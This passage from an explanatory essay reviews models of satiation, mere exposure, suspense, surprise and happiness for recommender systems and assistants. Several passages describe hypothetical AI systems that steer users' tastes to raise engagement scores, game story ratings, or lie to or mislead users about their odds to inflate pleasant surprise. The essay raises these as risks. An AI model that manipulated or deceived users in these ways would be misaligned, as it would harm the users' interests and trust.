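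To plan, the assistant needs $g$, $k$ and $b$ for every song. Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan, which first plays each song many times in a row. It then estimates the three numbers from the responses and plans the remaining turns in batches as if the estimates were correct.

Song A illustrates the estimation step. Four plays in a row give rewards of 10, 8, 7 and 6.5. The first is the base reward, and the shortfalls from it are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5. Each shortfall after the first is half the previous one plus 2. The multiplier is $g$, so $g$ is 0.5, and the added constant is $k \times g$, so $k$ is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. With noisy data, the algorithm fits a straight line to pairs of successive shortfalls. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of plays, so halving it takes four times as many plays.

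The listener has a worse experience during exploration, which takes about $T^{2/3}$ of the $T$ total turns, or 100 turns out of 1,000. With only songs A and B, Mara would hear each one fifty times in a row. Her average reward during those 100 turns would be 4.66, against 7.29 under a good plan, and a real listener would probably have deleted the app. Exploration takes a smaller share of turns as the total grows, falling to 1% of a million turns, but someone who plays forty songs a day would need 68 years to reach a million.

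Liu and colleagues show that the algorithm can also explore by playing the songs in rotation instead of back to back, as long as the gap between plays of each song stays constant, and that their limit on its total losses grows at the same rate. But the assistant learns about satiation more slowly this way, because a song that has rested for several turns provides less information about how satiation carries over from one turn to the next. With five songs in rotation and $g$ at 0.5, the guaranteed limit on the error in $g$ is sixteen times looser than with back-to-back plays, for the same error in the fitted line.

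The model also treats songs as separate, although a diner who is sick of one pizzeria will probably avoid the one next door. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, allow for this with a hidden state that all the options share:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad r_t = u_t^{\top} C x_t + z_t$$

In this formula, $u_t$ describes the recommendation and $x_t$ is a list of hidden numbers, such as how tired Mara is of techno and of guitars. The table $B$ determines how a recommendation changes those numbers, $A$ determines how long the effects last, and $C$ determines how they alter the reward $r_t$. The terms $w_t$ and $z_t$ are noise. In this model, one techno track can reduce her enjoyment of every other techno track. The system explores by choosing at random, which is more pleasant for the listener than fifty repeats,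 but exploration still takes on the order of $T^{2/3}$ turns. Finding the best sequence afterwards is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently, so Choi and colleagues use approximations.

A long exploration phase now looks avoidable. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) presents an algorithm that divides the turns into short blocks. Before each block, it picks the sequence that would do best under an optimistic reading of the data so far, and it updates its estimates when the block ends. The system therefore learns while it serves the user. Over $T$ turns, the guaranteed limit on total losses grows with $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. For a million turns, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The proof assumes that the system can solve each block's planning problem exactly,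 and all the tests of these algorithms used simulated users.

### Testing the assumption with comics

In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's enjoyment depends on what they have just seen. They recruited online workers to read 50 newspaper comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Forty people read the series in rotation, while another 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics in the same order within each series, so if preferences were fixed, the average ratings should have been about the same.

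Ratings for the liberal political series, drawn by Nick Anderson, were 0.57 points higher when it was mixed with the others (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). The conservative political series and the family series were also rated higher in the mixed order, while the differences for the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. The table shows the rating in the mixed order minus the rating in blocks for everyone, for people who read comics daily, and for people who read them less often.

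| Series | Everyone | 95% interval | Daily readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | +0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 | −0.66 | +1.48 |
| Political (conservative) | +0.45 | 0.16 to 0.74 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Family | +0.29 | 0.04 to 0.55 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gag | +0.13 | −0.10 to 0.37 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.20 to 0.29 | −0.65 | +0.55 |

Overall, spacing a series out made people enjoy it more, which fits satiation. But the evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest, because Liu and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual ratings as if they were independent, and someone who rates one comic generously will tend to rate the next one generously too. Over all 50 comics, the mixed group gave an average total of 316.5 points and the block group 301.6, while the reported 95% ranges for those totals were 216 to 417 and 201 to 427. Fatigue could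 also explain the result. Readers in the block group had already read forty comics when they started the last series, whereas the mixed order spread every series over the whole session.

The split by reading habits is more surprising. Daily readers preferred blocks for all five series. The rebounding model can't produce that result, because in it a recent play can only lower enjoyment. Perhaps daily readers get into the rhythm of a series, so that each strip helps them enjoy the next. But there were only 17 daily readers in the mixed group and 16 in the block group. A few generous raters in the block group would raise its scores for every series, which is the pattern in the table. The experiment is decent evidence that order matters, but it doesn't establish how fast people tire or recover, and a planner needs those rates.

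### When exposure raises liking

People can come to like things through repeated exposure, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt et al., 2022) cites an experiment in which people saw pictures of made-up products in different shapes. Each extra exposure raised a shape's rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The paper also cites evidence in the other direction, from a study in which people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

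In their formula for mere exposure, each item the system shows moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards that item. If the fraction is a tenth and Mara starts at 0 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with jazz, her taste reaches 0.1 after one jazz track, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. Rest alone doesn't undo the movement, so this is a change in taste, not satiation in reverse.

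In Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, the system shows a short menu and the person picks from it. The chance of picking an item depends on a fading memory of earlier picks. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the weight of item $i$ in memory is

$$v_{t+1}(i) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-s}\,\mathbf{1}(i=i_s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-s}}$$

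where $i_s$ is the item picked in round $s$ and $\mathbf{1}(i=i_s)$ is 1 if that item was $i$ and 0 otherwise. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a pick from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. Each item has a score that depends on this memory, and the person picks from the menu in proportion to the scores. The general model lets scores fall with familiarity, as satiation would require, or rise with it.

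Agarwal and Brown show that a system can eventually steer a user towards almost any mix of items by choosing what to leave off the menu, if the user's preferences are what they call scale-bounded. An item's score then stays within a fixed factor of $(1-\lambda)v_i + \lambda$, where $v_i$ measures the item's familiarity. Scores rise roughly in line with familiarity, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps forgotten items from dropping to zero. Suppose Mara has lately picked only techno and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Techno scores 1, and jazz and folk score 0.1 each. If the system offers techno and jazz, she picks jazz about 9% of the time. If it offers jazz and folk, she picks jazz half the time, and each pick makes the next one more likely. Steering works only if her memory fades, because otherwise her past choices accumulate until new ones barely change her preferences.

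Under satiation alone, a planning system can raise Mara's total only by timing the songs well. If exposure also raises liking, the system can raise the total by giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy. Curmei and colleagues demonstrate the problem by simulating a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's tastes have just been moving. It moved the user's tastes by design, which let it score higher on both engagement and diversity than a standard method that makes the best possible trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed.

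### What the plan maximises

All of these methods look for the sequence that maximises the total of some quantity. Liu and colleagues use the person's enjoyment, as far as ratings capture it. Darmasubramanian and colleagues use the advertiser's reward, which could be the chance of a purchase, and Agarwal and Brown use the recommender's reward from each pick. The mathematics of spacing and recovery is nearly the same in each case, so a good model of how Mara tires of things is as useful for selling to her as for pleasing her.

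The sequence with the highest total rating may not be the one a user would choose on reflection, even when the ratings are her own. In the comics study, other participants received recommendations from standard bandit algorithms or chose the next series themselves. One algorithm had the highest average total, 324 points, and 77% of its users said afterwards that the sequence had captured their preferences well. Another averaged 308 points, and 80% of its users said the same, as did 81% of the people who chose for themselves. With about forty people per algorithm, these percentages are too close to rank, but they are no evidence that a higher total left people more satisfied.

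Adding up ratings also treats Mara's enjoyment as a series of separate moments. She may want to play a song until she tires of it during the week she falls in love with it, and never hear it again, because that week will be worth remembering. The planner would ration the song instead, because that gives a higher total. The total also wouldn't fall if a notification spoiled her birthday playlist.

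## Treating surprise as a preference about what one learns and when

The third view starts from losses like Mara's spoiled birthday playlist, which scores for the songs alone can't measure. A wish to be surprised is about a person's beliefs over time: what they expect now, what they might learn next, and how long they have to wait to learn it.

The view is most convincing where information is a large part of what people enjoy. Giving away the result of a football match or the end of a detective novel doesn't change the match or the book, but it would annoy most people. A system that writes stories or plans presents has to decide what to reveal and when. If its reward has no term for what the person knows, its training gives it no incentive to withhold information.

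### Suspense and surprise as movements of belief

The standard formal account comes from Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*. Suppose the assistant writes Mara a murder mystery in weekly episodes, and let $p_t$ be the probability, in her mind, that the gardener is guilty after episode $t$. Surprise is about how far her belief has just moved, and suspense is about how far it may be about to move. For a question with two possible answers, the basic versions are

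$$\text{surprise}_t = |p_t - p_{t-1}|, \qquad \text{suspense}_t = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_t\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\big]}$$

The quantity under the root is the variance of her next belief. If Mara is at 50% and the next episode is equally likely to take her to 40% or 60%, the variance is 0.01 and the suspense is 0.1. The square root gives variance diminishing returns, so two fairly tense episodes are better than one very tense episode and one in which nothing happens.

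Suspense depends partly on things that never happen. Suppose instead that the next episode has a five-in-six chance of raising Mara's belief in the gardener's guilt to 60% and a one-in-six chance of lowering it to 0%. Her average next belief is still 50%, but the variance rises to 0.05 and the suspense to about 0.22. If the episode then raises her belief to 60%, the two versions would have identical records of everything she heard and how likely she thought the gardener's guilt was at each point. Even a history-dependent reward would miss the difference unless the history included what she thought might come next.

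Ely and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the two men's semi-finals of the 2011 US Open, estimating each player's chance of winning after every point. Federer had several match points against Djokovic and lost, while Nadal dominated Murray from the start. The Federer-Djokovic match produced more suspense and more surprise. They also describe football as suspenseful, because a goal probably won't come in any given minute but would greatly change each team's chance of winning. Basketball produces surprise through frequent scoring, which shifts those chances slightly back and forth every minute.

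The suspense formula has some direct support. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* describes an experiment with a game based on blackjack, designed to produce many patterns of suspense. The formula explained players' reports of suspense well, but most of the simpler rules the researchers tried could not account for when suspense rose and fell.

### How much a story can supply

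A reader who updates her beliefs correctly can have them move only so much. She cannot expect the next episode to make her more suspicious of the gardener, because if she did, she should already be more suspicious. Her next change of belief therefore averages zero, whatever has happened so far.

Her total change over a story of $T$ episodes is the sum of the changes in each one:

$$p_T - p_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

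Now square both sides and average over all the ways the story could go. The right-hand side contains the square of each change and the products of different changes. The products average zero, because the later change in each pair averages zero whatever the earlier one was. If the last episode settles the matter, $p_T$ is 1 with probability $p_0$ and 0 otherwise, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_T-p_0)^2\big] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

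So the expected squared changes add up to the variance Mara started with. At even odds that is 0.25, and if she begins 90% sure of the gardener's guilt it is only 0.09. Ely and colleagues call this a "budget of variance". (They add up the changes for both answers, guilty and innocent, so their figure for even odds is 0.5.) A writer can't enlarge the budget by adding clues, but can choose how to spread it over the episodes. Because of the diminishing returns, an even spread gives the most suspense:

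| Episodes | Variance per episode | Suspense per episode | Total suspense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.0156 | 0.125 | 2 |

A spoiler resolves all the uncertainty at once, which produces the least total surprise possible for a story that reveals its ending. Ely and colleagues mention a study by Christenfeld and Leavitt that found readers preferred spoiled stories, but they doubt the result because the effect appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when they worked it into the text.

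The limit on supply follows from probability theory alone, but the benefit of spreading depends on taking the square root of the variance. If Mara's suspense were the variance itself, every row of the table would total 0.25. With the square root, 1,600 episodes would give a total of 20, which is implausibly high for a single question about a gardener. Ely and colleagues accept that this is unappealing, and suggest dividing the total by the square root of the number of periods or subtracting the value of the audience's time.

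To spread the variance evenly, a writer needs a particular kind of plot. For four episodes and even odds, the first takes Mara to 75% or 25%. If it takes her to 75%, the rest go as follows, as long as no twist occurs:

| Episode | Belief before | Belief if the evidence holds | Chance of a twist | Belief after a twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 85% | 93% | 9% | 7% |
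| 4 | 93% | 100% | 7% | 0% |

Twists become rarer and larger as the story goes on. To give a sport the same pattern, Ely and colleagues propose that the last team to score should win and that the goal should shrink during the match.

### Why some of the stories have to be dull

A writer who wants to maximise surprise needs a different plan. With three episodes and even odds, the first episode again takes Mara to 25% or 75%. The second is equally likely to settle the question or bring her back to 50%, in which case the third settles it. Half of the stories are settled by the second episode and give a total surprise of 0.5. The other half give 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1, so the average is 0.75.

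Suppose Mara rates each story when it ends, and her ratings rise with her surprise. A system trained on those ratings would learn, correctly, that stories in which the second episode reopens the case are twice as good, so it would start to write only those. After some weeks she would notice that the first episode's evidence never holds up and stop believing it. Her belief would then stay at 50% until the last scene, and the total surprise in every story would be 0.5. By choosing the better story each time, the system would have reduced her average surprise by a third.

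No individual rating was wrong in this example. The value of the exciting stories depended on the dull ones, and a reward model that scores finished stories one at a time cannot represent that dependence. Ely and colleagues make the same point about a television channel that replays old matches. If it shows only comebacks, a comeback surprises nobody, so it must also show some matches where one team took an early lead and kept it. Ely and colleagues suspect that competition makes the problem worse, since every publisher is tempted to drop the dull stories.

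Suspense is easier to supply honestly than surprise because, under the suspense-maximising plan, every possible story contains the same amount of suspense. The writer therefore has no reason to produce one kind of story more often than the plan specifies.

### When unpredictability is worth choosing

Ely and colleagues mostly set aside which ending the audience is hoping for. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2022), in *Adversarial forecasters, surprises and randomization*, combine the two. They imagine an opponent who knows the true odds and announces whatever forecast will make the outcome least surprising on average. A person facing odds $F$ then gets

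$$V(F) = \mathbb{E}_F[v(x)] + \min_{\hat F}\,\mathbb{E}_F[\sigma(x,\hat F)]$$

where $v(x)$ is how much she likes outcome $x$, and $\sigma(x,\hat F)$ is how surprising $x$ is after the forecast $\hat F$. The opponent is only a mathematical device. It stands for the best expectations anyone could form, so the person gets surprise from real unpredictability and not from somebody's bad guesses.

In their main example, a fan watches her team. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and surprise is the squared error of the forecast, multiplied by a number $c$ for how much she enjoys it. The best forecast is the true probability $p$ of a win, so

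$$V(p) = p + c\,p(1-p)$$

If $c$ is 1 or less, she does best with a certain win. If $c$ is 2, she wants her team to win but would rather not know that it will, because a certain win still gives her 1, while a 75% chance of winning gives 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125, the highest value available.

A system that learned fixed scores would mishandle this fan. At 75% wins, each win gives her 1 + 2 × 0.25² = 1.125 and each loss gives her 2 × 0.75² = 1.125. Because her average ratings for wins and losses are equal, the system would treat every mix as equally good. But if it showed her only wins, each would be worth 1, and if it showed her only losses, each would be worth nothing. The best policy is a specific mixture, which can't be determined from the averages. Standard RLHF has the same problem. Its expected reward is a plain average over answers, so a single best answer always does at least as well as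 any mixture. The penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves some randomness, but does so regardless of whether users enjoy it.

A taste for surprise can also make a cautious person seek risk. Suppose a meal of quality $x$, between 0 and 1, gives Mara enjoyment of $x - x^2/2$. A dependable restaurant with a quality of 0.5 gives her 0.375. A new one that is equally likely to be awful (0) or wonderful (1) gives her 0.25 on average, so she would choose the dependable one if she cared only about the food. If she also enjoys surprise, measured as before by the squared error with $c$ equal to 1, the new restaurant gives her another 0.25. Its total of 0.5 is then higher than the dependable restaurant's 0.375. In general, Corrao and colleagues show that a taste for surprise makes a person less averse to risk than her enjoyment of the outcomes alone would, and that it makes her seek risk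 if her aversion is mild enough.

They also show that adding a good option can make a bad one worth accepting. Offered a choice between a bad evening (−1) and a neutral one (0), such a person takes the neutral evening every time. If a good evening (+1) is added, she most prefers a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the good evening and a quarter chance of the bad one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to menus of several options, a new option reduces every old option's share of the choices, so it can never make a bad option more popular.

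### When people would rather know at once

A rival theory treats the same movements of belief as mostly unpleasant. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2009 that people feel good news as a gain and bad news as a loss, and that losses hurt more. Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, write the total as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(\Delta_t)$$

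where $\Delta_t$ is the change during period $t$ in how good the person expects the outcome to be, and $\mu$ converts that change into a feeling.

Suppose Mara has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and she feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If she learns the result all at once, she gains 0.5 or loses 0.5, and her average feeling is (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25. If a first message moves her chance of winning to 25% or 75% and a second gives the result, her average is about −0.31. Correct beliefs rise as much as they fall on average, so her expected feeling is always minus half the expected total movement in her beliefs. The other theory treats this movement as surprise and adds it as a benefit, so a system that maximised surprise for Mara would maximise her distress.

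Duraj and He argue that this version is too simple, because a second piece of bad news usually hurts less when it arrives with the first. If doubling the size of a change less than doubles its effect, people should prefer to get good news in instalments and bad news all at once. In one of their examples, Ann is waiting to hear about a job. An offer could come on any day of the week, but a rejection would come only on Friday. Each day without an email is a small disappointment, so she sets a filter to hold the firm's messages until Friday afternoon. In another, Bob has a relative in quarantine who will either fall ill suddenly or stay well. He phones every day because each call is likely to reassure him a little more.

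Economists test these theories by letting people choose how to learn a result that they can no longer affect. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024), 125 students each picked one of three closed boxes, knowing that either one or two of them held $10. In some rounds they chose whether all the boxes would be opened immediately or two minutes later. In other rounds the boxes were opened one at a time, a minute apart, and students chose whether their own came first, so that they learned the result immediately, or last, so that they learned it gradually. The table shows how many of the students who were not indifferent chose to know immediately.

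| What the student chose between | One box has a prize | Two boxes have prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing immediately or two minutes later | 66% | 65% |
| Knowing immediately or gradually | 39% | 59% |

Most students wanted to know immediately, except when there was one prize and the alternative was to learn gradually. With one prize, if the first box is empty, a student's chance of winning rises from a third to a half, and if it holds the prize, she has lost. With two prizes, a prize in the first box lowers her chance from two-thirds to a half, and an empty box means she has won.

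The suspense and surprise formulas cannot explain the difference, because they don't distinguish good news from bad. The two cases differ only in that every probability $p$ becomes $1-p$, so the formulas score them the same. News utility with diminishing sensitivity does better. If feelings equal the square root of the size of each change and losses count the same as gains, learning gradually scores about 0.08 with one prize and learning immediately scores −0.11. With two prizes the scores are −0.08 and 0.11, so the preference flips as it did among the students. Gul and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which people give extra weight to the best and worst moments along the way and enjoy a path that looked promising even if it ended badly.

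Students' preferences varied widely. Of the students who were not indifferent throughout, 29% were "thrill seekers" who never paid to wait for a single announcement but wanted gradual news in the one-prize case. Another 22% always wanted to know as early as possible, and 13% always wanted to know late. About a third of students would not give up their preferred way of learning even for 50 cents.

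Larger studies have found a more complicated pattern. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, ran three laboratory experiments with 1,182 people and two field studies with 1,226. In the laboratory, people with an even chance of winning $10 chose between sources of clues about the result. They would all learn the result itself half an hour later. Most preferred a source that gave rare but decisive good news to one that gave rare but decisive bad news. The field studies, which concerned genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease and performance on an intelligence test, found the same preference. Gauriot, Liu and colleagues, in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, later reproduced the results from the data.

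This looks like the opposite of what the students wanted, since their favourite gradual option had decisive bad news. But the main laboratory experiments by Masatlioglu and colleagues began at even odds and compared two kinds of partial clue, whereas the students began at one-third or two-thirds and compared gradual news with the whole truth. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) notes that people who avoid information often want early news when they are optimistic and late news when they are pessimistic, so the starting odds may matter in themselves. Duraj and He count two experiments that find people prefer to learn everything at once and four that find they don't.

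Waiting to learn whether one has won ten dollars also differs from reading a detective story, because people mostly want to know whether they have won money but read mysteries in order to wonder. The best evidence from entertainment is a study of 2.8 million matches of the video game League of Legends by Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues, two of whom work for the game's maker, Riot Games. They found that players' engagement fitted both a liking for suspense and surprise and an aversion to losses, so the two theories may both be partly right about the same person. They then looked for the way of revealing information that would maximise engagement. The best one increased play by 43% of the difference in play between winners and losers. This shows that the timing of information affects how much people play, but not that playing more was good for them.

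An assistant therefore can't infer from Mara's love of mysteries that she wants suspense about a job application. It would have to learn her preference separately for different kinds of news, and perhaps for different odds.

### Pleasure from beating expectations

Some surprises are pleasant because they bring more than the person expected. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* explains that an unexpected reward is good news and a missing one is bad news, whereas a failed prediction about what one will see or hear may be neither. Suspense and surprise, as Ely and colleagues define them, are not positive or negative in this way, because a fall in belief counts as much as a rise.

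Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured the signed kind. People chose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results, and after every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. The equation that best explained the ratings was

$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

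Here $H_t$ is happiness after trial $t$ and $w_0$ is the person's baseline. $CR_j$ is the sure amount if she took it on trial $j$, and $EV_j$ is the average value of the gamble if she took that instead. $RPE_j$, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus that average. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of past events fades. Its average was 0.61, so winning £1 five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of winning it now.

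The first 26 participants each made 150 choices in a brain scanner, and the equation explained an average of 47% of the variation in their happiness ratings. It also worked in two further laboratory experiments with 22 and 21 people, many of them from the first group, and among 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. In the scanner experiment, people earned about £8.50 on top of the £20 they started with, but they were no happier at the end. Winning nothing lowered happiness when the alternative was winning £2 and raised it when the alternative was losing £2.

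Expectations enter the equation twice. A promising gamble makes people happier while they wait, even if they never learn the result, but it also makes any given result less pleasing. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) quotes a version with weights of 0.35 for the gamble's average value and 0.8 for the error. Raising the expectation by one unit adds 0.35, then subtracts 0.8 once the result is known, for a net loss of 0.45.

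The equation's fit is weaker evidence that expectations matter than it appears. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed the ratings of 17,658 phone players, the equation had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, while a simple sum of recent winnings had a correlation of 0.59. The gambles in that game were worth close to nothing on average, so winnings and prediction errors were almost the same. Rutledge and colleagues provided better evidence in a laboratory experiment that hid the results of half the gambles. This let them separate the effect of choosing a promising gamble from the effect of comparing its result with what was expected. The two effects went in opposite directions, as the equation requires, but the experiment had only 21 participants.

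Later work supports the main pattern, with some qualifications. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a term for gradual drift in mood to the equation and fitted it to four groups of 44 to 747 people. It explained between 47% and 69% of the variation in mood on average, and errors again mattered more than expected values. People with more traits specific to depression reacted less strongly to errors, and those with more traits specific to anxiety reacted more strongly, although the link with anxiety was small and became clear only when the non-clinical groups were pooled. If the depression finding is right, the same pleasant surprise would improve a depressed listener's mood less than another listener's. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) found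 that happiness varied with errors about how likely a reward was, which help people learn, but not with errors about its size, which did not help them learn in this task.

### Why correct expectations leave nothing to beat

Daswani and Leike go further and define happiness as prediction error. They consider a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that acts to collect rewards and keeps an estimate $\hat V$ of how much reward lies ahead. Its happiness at time $t$ is

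$$r_t + \delta\,\hat V(h_t) - \hat V(h_{t-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward it has just received, $h_t$ is its history so far, and $\delta$ makes later rewards count for less. Happiness is positive when the reward and the new outlook together beat the old estimate. One of their examples is a nervous-free flyer, Mary, who gets a free drink just before the pilot announces that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her outlook is so much worse that she is unhappy overall.

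They divide such happiness into luck, when chance turns out well, and pessimism, when the agent expected too little. Luck averages out to zero, and an agent that knows its world perfectly has no pessimism, so its expected happiness is zero at every moment, however large its rewards. The mystery reader's next change of belief averages zero for the same reason.

Suppose Mara has an equal chance of winning £2 or nothing, and knows it. She expects £1, so her errors are +£1 and −£1, which average zero. If the assistant tells her that the chance of winning is only 25%, she expects 50p. Her errors are then +£1.50 and −50p, which average +50p per play. She will enjoy this until she notices that she wins half the time. To keep the average error positive, the assistant would have to keep her expectations lower than her actual average winnings.

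The assistant could do so by making everything sound worse, but Mara would then look forward to less, which counts as a loss in the equation of Rutledge and colleagues. Pessimism can also keep people from trying things. In another example from Daswani and Leike, a pessimistic agent never makes a move that loses 1 at first and gains 2 on every turn afterwards, so it stays at zero while a more hopeful agent does well. Deception has the same drawbacks and also gives Mara a reason to stop believing the assistant. The remaining option is to introduce new uncertainty. A new mystery has its own variance of 0.25, and an unfamiliar kind of music may turn out better than she guessed. Such honest novelty produces positive errors on average only while she underestimates it, but if she likes suspense for its own sake, she can keep enjoying it even when her expectations are perfectly calibrated.

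Prediction error does not fully explain happiness. In the long-running surveys, people stay less satisfied for as long as they are unemployed, even though after a year they are no longer surprised to have no job. Those surveys measure satisfaction with life, which differs from momentary happiness, but a system should care about both. Even in the gambling experiments, only the error term averages zero. The weights on sure rewards and expected values are positive, so a person with correct expectations is still happier on average when her prospects are better. A system that managed Mara's expectations instead of improving what she gets would neglect the happiness that comes from better prospects.

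### Permission to keep a secret

To surprise someone, a system has to withhold something it knows, but people usually want an assistant to tell them what it knows. Withholding might be acceptable if the person consents in advance, the surprises are limited to certain subjects, and the system later discloses what it withheld.

People can consent in advance to being surprised. In the model by Ely and colleagues, the audience knows the writer's policy, including how likely each twist is, and is still surprised because it doesn't know which story it has got. Mara can likewise agree to a policy without knowing any particular secret. But the timing of the request can reveal the secret. Suppose her friends organise a birthday party one year in five. If the assistant asks permission to hide something only in the years when there is a party, she can infer from the question that there is one. Asking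 every January leaves her belief at 20%, so she can still be surprised.

The same goes for her questions. If she asks in June whether anyone is planning something, "I don't discuss birthday plans" is harmless only if the assistant says it every year, including years when nobody has planned anything. This refusal doesn't require the assistant to say anything false. Allowing it to lie would be more dangerous, even if it considered only her feelings. Duraj and He analyse an informed, benevolent sender who cannot commit to telling the truth. When the news is bad, the sender is tempted to offer false hope, because the pleasure now outweighs the added disappointment later. The listener anticipates this, so unless she is sufficiently averse to losses, she learns nothing from the sender's messages before the outcome arrives.

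People also consent to broad policies without imagining the cases, so limits on subject matter help. All of the suspense models assume that the audience cannot use the information, so a natural limit is to let the assistant withhold only what would not change a decision that matters to Mara. It may hide the contents of a playlist, but not a medical result, a price or a cancelled train, unless she has asked not to be told. Ely and colleagues add that people awaiting the outcome of surgery are in no mood for entertainment. The limit has to apply to the situation as well as the topic, because a party on Saturday is a harmless secret until Mara starts to buy a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon for that weekend. The assistant should then speak up, even if it spoils the surprise.

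This limit also rules out some uses of the happiness equation. Rutledge and colleagues calculate that passengers would feel better about a one-hour delay if the airline had first warned of a 50% chance of a six-hour one. The airline should give such a warning if it is true, because passengers need it in order to rebook, but an invented warning would lead some of them to rebook for nothing.

Telling Mara afterwards what was withheld sacrifices little suspense, since a plan that maximises suspense reveals everything by the end anyway. It lets her check that the assistant stayed within the limits and withdraw her consent if she didn't enjoy the result. She should also be able to see how often the assistant withheld something when nothing exciting followed, because training on her reactions will push the system to drop those occasions. But disclosure can't replace the limit on subject matter,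 because it comes too late to undo a decision she made without the information. For example, she may already have paid for Lisbon by the time she learns, on Saturday evening, why nobody mentioned the party.

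## Keeping boredom and favouring novelty that teaches

A system that plans around satiation treats Mara's growing tired of songs as a problem. If a pill could keep every song as fresh as on first hearing, the system's best plan would be to give her the pill and play her favourite song for ever. On the fourth view, that plan would make her worse off, because tiring of things is part of what people value. A system should leave boredom in place and respond to it with something worth learning.

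The view's main attraction is that it explains what is wrong with trivial variety. An assistant that has to raise a diversity score can do so by playing Mara forty remixes of one techno track. She might not skip any of them, and the evening would then score well on real-time reward even though she had heard essentially the same track forty times.

### What people ought to tire of

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues for keeping boredom in "In Praise of Boredom", a January 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He counts boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the few human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. The post belongs to his series on fun theory, which LessWrong, a forum he founded, describes as the study of how to design for fun in a future society, including whether people would ever run out of it.

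People don't want to tire of everything. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, which is very repetitive but supports everything else they do. Getting bored with thinking wouldn't help either. A scientist who tired of changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and decided to believe an internet message board instead, would be making a mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that people should seek novelty at a level between basic functions like breathing and general ways of thinking, in the particular games they play, problems they solve and stories they read.

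At that middle level, his test is whether a person can still learn from an activity. Someone who replays one level of Super Mario Brothers forever eventually stops learning from it, and changing the shade of the pixels each time wouldn't give them anything new to learn. He concedes that boredom itself probably responds to cruder cues, such as predictability and effort. His claim is about how boredom should work in the long run, so Mara's skips are only indirect evidence for or against it.

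The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car, they want it for status. Another commenter replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since even these people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. The reply is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. Weekly bowling is either the same activity each time or a new set of problems, depending on how closely one looks, and someone determined to defend the theory can find a lesson in nearly anything.

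*Complex Novelty*, which Yudkowsky published a month earlier, discusses an extreme case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character called Peer lives as software and has altered himself to find whatever he is doing fascinating. He has written over three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. Now he carves table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, because the latest leg teaches Peer nothing new. One reader replied that four legs could at least make a table, and that people can enjoy making things without justifying the educational value of every action.

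### Whether any capable agent would get bored

Yudkowsky argues that boredom would have to be built into a machine, because good strategy alone would not produce it. An agent that explores only as a means to something else will stop when exploring no longer serves that purpose.
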